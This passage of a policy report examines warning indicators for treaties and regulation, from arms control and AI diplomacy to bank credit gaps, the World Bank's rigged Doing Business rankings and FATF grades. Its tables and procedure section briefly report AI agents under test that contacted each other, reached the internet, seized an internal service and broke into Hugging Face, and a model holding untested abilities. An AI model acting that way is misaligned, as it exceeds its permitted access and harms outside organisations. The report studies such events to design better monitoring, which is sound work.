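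Opening the channel will therefore be weak evidence that it works. The two governments could hold drills and measure how long a message takes to reach someone with the authority to act. The strongest evidence would be a government promptly reporting an incident that embarrassed it. Outsiders might never learn of such a report, so they would have to rely on what the governments chose to disclose.

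The leaders' statements about human control are even weaker signs. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). After the two presidents met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement. Neither government has said what would count as a breach, so the promise gives no lead time and is easy to fake. The promise also concerns weapons, where Harack and colleagues think verification is least likely to work.

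Britain's proposal has more that outsiders could check. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. For now it is only a plan for an agreement, and a long list of signatories would show little if the terms were easy to meet. The most useful early sign will be the wording on independent checks. A promise to encourage them would be almost impossible to break, but outsiders could spot a failure within months if the text named the inspectors, gave them access and set dates.

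### Secrecy and parity

Arms control may be a poor model for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would also have to revise their methods every 6 to 24 months as AI changed. People qualified to inspect AI companies could earn $500,000 to $3 million a year working for those companies, while nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

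Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, raises a deeper objection about secrecy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

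An inspector who learns how a country uses its AI chips may also learn which sites do military work, where the bottlenecks are and how fast a company runs its experiments. Daley expects better AI to make this worse, because it can extract more from the same data, including data that inspectors stored years earlier. A government that fears this will reveal less, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying and more likely to demand further access.

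The main technical answer to the risk of leaking secrets is the neutral data centre, which would reveal to the other side only whether the rules had been kept. Daley agrees with the aim and wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collect and keep. But he says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks only in six limited tasks, and he calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile government. In the meantime, governments could begin with the methods that expose least. Counting chips and limiting the links between them reveal much less than reading code. Even a chip's location can be a military secret, so Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could monitor without knowing exactly where they were.

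Better technology can't resolve the other part of the objection. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted roughly equal forces. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to accept equality or to let its rival see how far ahead it is. Daley grants this and proposes a weaker bargain. Each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no cap on their size. That might appeal to both while neither is confident of staying ahead, but it would give warning of a dangerous model without forbidding it.

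MIRI's position implies a different reply. The institute believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. If so, the winner of the race would gain nothing, so it would give up nothing by accepting equality. But this argument can persuade governments only if their leaders accept the premise, and ChinaTechNews reported in September that Trump had repeatedly dismissed such fears.

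Joint technical work would be a better early sign of interest than more statements. For two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, an international group of scientists developed and tested methods later used in the treaty's verification system. Daley wants something similar for AI, in much shorter cycles. If American and Chinese engineers started testing monitoring equipment together, both governments would be giving up some secrecy, and they would learn which methods work before they had to rely on them.

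## How to choose and test indicators: what the cases share and where they differ

Most regimes did not learn what their indicators missed until after a failure. When the indicator that people relied on gave no warning, the lead-time column in the table below adds the best warning they had from another source.

| Case | Indicator relied on | Kind | What it missed | Lead time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
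| Syria's chemical weapons | Declared stocks destroyed | Check result | Undeclared weapons | None; gaps in the declaration gave about 3 years | First penalties 4 years after the 2017 attacks |
| Texas City refinery | Injury rate | Failure in use | Leaks and faulty instruments | None; a 2002 study gave 31 months | Too little to prevent the explosion |
| Oil tankers | Ships with segregated ballast tanks | Check result | Dumped fuel sludge | Years, starting in the shipyard | Port officials could detain the ship |
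| CFC-11 | Reported production | Self-reported figure | Illegal factories | None; air measurements gave decades before a failed ozone recovery | Emissions from eastern China fell within about a year |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared fuel still in place | Check result | Secret enrichment | None | Only after the Gulf War |
| North Korea | Plutonium samples | Check result | How much plutonium was hidden | 14 years before the first test | Delayed the bomb but did not prevent it |
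| Iran since 2019 | Uranium stock and enrichment level | Check result | Iran's intentions | Months at first, later one or two weeks | Sanctions and talks did not restore the limits |
| INF Treaty | Old missiles destroyed | Check result | A new missile | None; intelligence on flight tests gave about 8 years | First complaint to Russia after 5 years |
| New START | Inspections per year | Activity measure | The political break | None; the end of talks gave almost 4 years | No successor treaty |
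| AI companies' pledges | Published safety frameworks | Activity measure | Whether a costly promise would last | None before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Outside criticism |
| GPT-6 Astra | Capability tests | Check result | Abilities the model had before the tests | 27 days before release | Stronger safeguards |
| Hugging Face break-in | Sightings of agents outside their limits | Precursor event | How the sightings were connected | 46 days | The tests continued |

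Seven of the twelve indicators are check results, and they appear among both the successes and the failures. A longer lead time didn't guarantee a better outcome either. North Korea built a bomb despite a lead time of fourteen years. Air measurements published five years after the CFC-11 cheating began were still early enough to protect the ozone layer's recovery.

A response came in time for the tankers, CFC-11 and the release of Astra. In each case, those who had to act could do so without the rule-breaker's consent or a vote among governments. That helps but doesn't guarantee a timely response, since OpenAI could also have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These twelve cases can't show how often indicators work in general, because people mostly investigate regimes after something has gone wrong.

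### Four faults and their remedies

Some indicators track the wrong hazard, as Hopkins argued BP's injury rate did. The remedy is to measure something that shares causes with the failure people fear.

Other indicators, like the fuel counts in Iraq, cover only declared activity. The remedy is evidence the government doesn't control, such as the plutonium samples from North Korea.

An indicator can also measure the right thing but leave too little time to act. A regime can then look for an earlier sign, respond faster, or slow the activity itself, as the 2015 nuclear deal did with Iran's enrichment.

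Finally, people may have a good warning and not act on it. Better detection doesn't cure this fault, as Iklé argued.

One can tell a lack of time from a lack of response by comparing the lead time with how long a useful response would have taken. By that test, BP's main problem was not a lack of time.

A single case can involve several failures. Syria's declaration was incomplete, and member states were slow to act after inspectors found the gaps. If a regime's weakness is its response, improving detection will only produce earlier warnings that nobody acts on.

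### A procedure for choosing indicators

These faults suggest a procedure:

1. Name the failure precisely, including who would suffer it. "An unsafe AI model" is too vague to measure.
2. Trace the steps that would lead to it, working backwards.
3. Find something observable at each step, preferably frequent enough to count.
4. Compare each indicator's lead time with the response time. Drop it as a warning if the response would come too late.
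5. Find an independent check, which means evidence that the party under suspicion can't alter.
6. Decide in advance who acts on the signal, what they will do and how soon.

Suppose the failure is that an AI agent under test breaks into another organisation's computers. The record of the 2026 break-in shows roughly how much warning each step could have given:

| Step towards the break-in | Possible indicator | Warning before the attack |
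|---|---|---|
| Agents receive tasks they can't complete honestly | Share of tasks that no model has solved | Available before the test |
| An agent tries to contact others | Messages in shared software | 60 days |
| Agents reach the internet | Unauthorised outside connections | 46 days |
| Someone takes over an internal service | Unexplained use of administrator powers | 6 days |

OpenAI needed less than a day to start shutting the test down after deciding to, so even the last sign came early enough for it to act. The earliest indicator, an agent being given an impossible task, provides the most warning but is the weakest evidence, because many agents with such tasks never try to escape. It could justify removing those tasks, which takes little effort. An unauthorised connection is much stronger evidence and could justify stopping the test.

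For the independent check, the company would need network records that the agents could not change. The last step would have mattered most on 27 June, when security staff found the message board and let the test continue. With a rule that any unauthorised contact between agents stops the test, they would not have had to make that decision. Mehta proposes something similar for the whole industry, with expert groups assigned to each type of threat before an incident occurs.

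### False alarms

A rule that stops a test after every alert will also stop many harmless tests. False alarms are especially common when the failure is rare, even if the indicator is fairly accurate.

Suppose that 2 of 100 parties to an agreement are cheating. An indicator catches 90% of cheats but also flags 10% of honest parties. On average it flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 cheats and 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 honest parties, so the share of flagged parties that are cheating is

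1.8 / (1.8 + 9.8) = 0.16.

About five out of six accusations would be wrong. The next table shows what would help:

| Situation | Cheats flagged | Honest parties flagged | Share of flagged parties that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original indicator | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| It catches every cheat | 2.0 | 9.8 | 17% |
| It flags only 1% of honest parties | 1.8 | 0.98 | 65% |
| A second, equally accurate check must agree | 1.62 | 0.98 | 62% |
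| 20 of the 100 parties cheat | 18 | 8 | 69% |

Catching every cheat hardly improves the result, because nearly all the errors are false alarms about the 98 honest parties. Adding a second check helps a great deal, but it takes time and lets more cheats escape (the two checks together catch 81% of them, instead of 90%). The two checks must also make mistakes for different reasons, because if both rely on the same faulty declaration, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

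A flag that is right only 16% of the time can still be useful if the response costs little. If an inspection costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of *H* when the party is cheating, it is worthwhile on average when 0.16 × *H* is greater than 1, which means *H* must be more than about 6. An inspection to prevent a nuclear bomb easily meets this condition. A trade embargo costs far more and hurts an honest party, so it needs stronger evidence.

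False alarms become a bigger problem when a test is repeated. If each honest party has an independent 10% chance of being falsely flagged each year, about 41% of them will be flagged at least once within five years (1 − 0.9^5). People who have investigated many false alarms may start to ignore the indicator, so a regime should count its false alarms as carefully as its successes.

### Testing an indicator against history

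Bank regulators have been able to estimate these error rates from past crises. One of their indicators is the credit gap, the difference between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend. If credit to households and companies is 150% of GDP and the trend is 142%, the gap is 8 percentage points. The idea is that unusually fast growth in lending tends to leave borrowers and banks vulnerable.

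Regulators calculate the trend by choosing the values τ that minimise

Σ(*y*ₜ − τₜ)² + λ × Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²,

where *y*ₜ is the credit-to-GDP ratio in quarter *t*. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second keeps it from bending sharply. A large λ produces a smoother trend. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but the credit gap uses 400,000 because credit booms and busts last much longer. The calculation for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter, so a test on past crises doesn't give the indicator knowledge of the future.

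The international banking rules known as Basel III use the gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital to absorb losses. Applied mechanically, the guide would require no extra capital below a gap of 2 points, then steadily more as the gap widens, reaching 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. A gap of 8 points would require about 1.9%. National authorities can depart from the guide.

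*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) compared six crisis indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. A lower alarm threshold catches more crises but causes more false alarms, and regulators disagree about whether a missed crisis or a false alarm is worse. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis therefore used a score that covers every possible threshold. The score is the probability that the indicator is higher at a randomly chosen time before a crisis than at a randomly chosen ordinary time. An indicator no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

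The credit gap was the best single indicator from five years to two years before a crisis. The share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments did better closer to the crisis. The Basel guidance calls for a signal at least two to three years ahead so that policy has time to take effect, so an indicator that becomes accurate only in the last few months would not qualify.

Researchers first documented the credit gap's value in 2002, and it still performed well when later studies included the 2008 crisis, which is a fairer test than fitting old data. Giese, Andersen and colleagues also found that it had given advance signals of past banking trouble in Britain, but they warned that this didn't guarantee future success.

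### What critics of the credit gap found

Several criticisms concern the trend. After a long boom the trend catches up with the ratio, so the gap can close while the danger remains. In the Netherlands the gap signalled trouble from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. The ratio can also rise because GDP has collapsed, so the gap may signal danger when a recession has already begun.

Another objection to using the gap to guide decisions as they arise is that new data can greatly change estimates of what the trend was a few years earlier. But when Drehmann and Tsatsaronis recalculated the gap with data from later years, it predicted crises better than the version regulators had at the time only in the last year before a crisis. At longer horizons, the version regulators had did much better.

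The evidence is weaker for emerging economies, where forecasts made more than three years ahead were only slightly better than chance and the sample contained at most ten crises. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best λ was much lower than the standard one. The standard λ may therefore suit the banking crises of recent decades better than banking crises in general.

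The criticisms support using the gap as one source of evidence. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that combinations of indicators predict crises better, and the Bank of England looks at 18. Basel III kept a single common guide partly because many countries lack data for the other indicators and one number is easier to understand.

### Regimes with few failures

Even bank regulators depend on pooling data from many countries, because the data generally include two or fewer crises per country. Most arms control and AI regimes have no comparable data to pool.

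With so few failures, a perfect record proves little. If an indicator gave a warning before all *n* past failures, the lowest true detection rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Past failures, all detected | Lowest compatible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |

Searching through many indicators makes the problem worse. Suppose someone examines 20 useless indicators after a single disaster, and each had an independent 10% chance of being high beforehand. The chance that at least one looks like a successful warning is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. People investigating a disaster do much the same thing, so the signs they find in the files need testing on other cases. Mehta's proposed index of sudden AI progress would have the same role as the credit gap, but there is no series of past AI disasters to test it on.

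Regimes with few failures can test parts of the process instead. They can check whether an indicator predicts precursor events, which are more common than failures. They can plant a violation, for example by leaving some chips off a register, and see whether inspectors find it. Drills can measure how long officials take to respond. None of these tests shows how a determined cheater would behave, but they can reveal slow responses or careless inspections before a real violation does.

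Simulation is another substitute. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) modelled AI agents in three imaginary healthcare organisations with 150, 400 and 800 beds. These started with 4, 10 and 22 agents and added more over six months. The researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each organisation and each way of governing the agents.

They then asked whether two indicators, the share of agents without an active owner and the share operating outside their approved settings, predicted the next month's incidents per agent when nobody governed the agents centrally. A correlation of 1 would mean that an indicator and later incidents always rose together, and −1 that one always fell as the other rose.

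| Organisation | Correlation with next month's incident rate |
|---|---|
| Small | About 0.42 |
| Medium | About 0.60 |
| Large | About −0.47 |

A manager in the large organisation who used the rule that worked in the medium one would have expected more incidents when the rate tended to be lower. The researchers suggest that the incident rate there levelled off while the indicators kept rising, and they conclude that organisations of different sizes may need different thresholds. But if the relationship really is negative, a new threshold alone would not help, because a higher reading would still go with fewer incidents per agent.

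The simulation is weak evidence of how often real hospitals would see this, because the researchers assumed all the probabilities and each six-month run contains only five pairs of consecutive months. They also assumed that record-keeping about owners would get worse over time without governance, so the positive correlations may partly reflect two things that rose in the same months. The result is still a useful warning against using one organisation's indicator in another without testing it there.

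### When a measure becomes a target

An indicator that passes every test can stop working once people use it to make decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point in 1975 about variables that guide policy, and it became known as Goodhart's law.

Sometimes an indicator loses its predictive value for a good reason. If regulators raise capital requirements whenever the credit gap is high, and this prevents crises, the gap will no longer predict them. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis argue that regulators should treat this as a success. But banks could also find ways to lend that the credit figures don't capture, and the gap would then lose its predictive value while the danger remained. To tell the two apart, regulators would have to check whether crises had become less frequent, which would suggest success, though they would need many years to be sure.

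The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows how the harmful version can develop. From 2004 it scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. Experts estimated, for example, how many days a hypothetical firm would need to register. By 2020 the report covered 11 subjects and ranked about 190 economies. The World Bank published it partly to encourage reform, and used it to justify or monitor many of its own projects.

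The ranking did attract governments' attention. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside review that the World Bank commissioned, noted that some countries may have made constructive reforms to raise their scores. Others reportedly adjusted minor technical rules that improved their rank with little effort. Since the experts assumed that firms followed every rule, a government could also improve its score by changing a law that most companies ignored.

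The evidence behind the indicators was not strong enough for this use. Studies had found that countries with better scores tended to have less corruption, more trade or more lending. Only one of the studies the World Bank cited for its indicators examined whether outcomes improved when scores changed. A well-run country may have quick registration and honest officials without one causing the other. In that case, speeding up registration elsewhere would raise the score without reducing corruption.

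The people who calculated the scores also came under pressure. The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm's findings appear in Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. In October 2017, the draft of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but its closest competitors had improved more. The World Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the ranking.

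According to the investigation, senior staff first considered adding Hong Kong's results to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th, but rejected this for political reasons. A small group then looked for data they could plausibly justify changing and altered three items. This raised China's score by less than one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. The lawyers reported that Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, had become directly involved in the effort to raise the ranking. She disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The lawyers did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

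The investigation also found that staff changed Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that the country would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank announced that it was ending *Doing Business* (World Bank, 2021).

Ranking countries strengthened the incentives. A country could improve and still fall in the rankings, and a tiny change in the data could move it several places. Alfaro and colleagues had advised the World Bank to drop the ranking, ask a representative sample of firms about their actual experience, and publish the anonymised answers so that others could repeat the calculations. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* added that World Bank projects should avoid using such global indicators as explicit goals for reform.

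The replacement, Business Ready, follows much of this advice. It covers both rules and practice and surveys both firms and experts, according to the World Bank's *General Methodology*. A World Bank official quoted by ThePrint said the report did not even use the word "rank". The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covered 101 economies and promised wider coverage in 2026. But anyone can turn published scores into a ranking, so governments will still have a reason to chase small gains. The firm surveys are probably the better protection, because a government can rewrite a law much more easily than it can change the experience of thousands of companies.

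### Separate grades for rules and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, also assesses both law and practice. Experts from other governments review each country and give it two sets of grades. Forty grades are for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws, regulations and powers that the standards require. Eleven are for effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves goals such as prosecuting money launderers and keeping criminals from hiding behind shell companies.

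FATF (2022) published the results for 120 countries and territories. The figures below are the percentages with satisfactory grades, meaning one of the top two of four levels:

| Group | Rules adopted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

If FATF had graded only countries' rules, the system would have looked like a success, since the equivalent figure in 2012 was only 36%. The second grade, for effectiveness, shows how much of that progress was only in the written rules. The gap was extreme for rules on who really owns companies, where 52% of countries had adequate laws and 9% were effective. FATF itself complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

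Part of the gap comes from the way FATF compiled the figures. It updated the grades for rules when countries fixed their laws after a review, but it took the grades for effectiveness from the original review. For one standard, on assessing risks, these updates raised the share of countries with satisfactory rules from just over 50% to 75%. Some countries may also have become more effective since their reviews, which the grades would not show. Even so, updates are unlikely to explain a difference of 55 percentage points.

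The reviews also seem to have influenced when countries assessed their risks, as the Paris summit seems to have done for the AI companies that published safety frameworks just before it. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had completed their risk assessment in the year before the reviewers visited. This left many governments little time to act on what they had found, so the reviewers could see a new document but few results.

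Two grades are only a partial remedy, because the grade for results can have the same weakness as the grade for rules. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, argues that FATF's method labels outputs and activities as outcomes, and so misses the policies' effect on crime. A country could investigate more launderers and confiscate more money while criminals laundered as much as before. Nobody has a reliable count of the money they launder, so reviewers can't easily check. The effectiveness grade is still closer to the goal than a list of laws, and a government has to do more to raise that grade.

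FATF has begun a new round of reviews, and its members adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Countries with weaknesses now get a list of key recommended actions with deadlines (FATF, 2025). If reviewers only check whether countries completed these actions, they will be measuring activity again. To judge results, they would have to examine what followed, such as whether banks reported more useful suspicions and whether prosecutors brought cases against the larger launderers.
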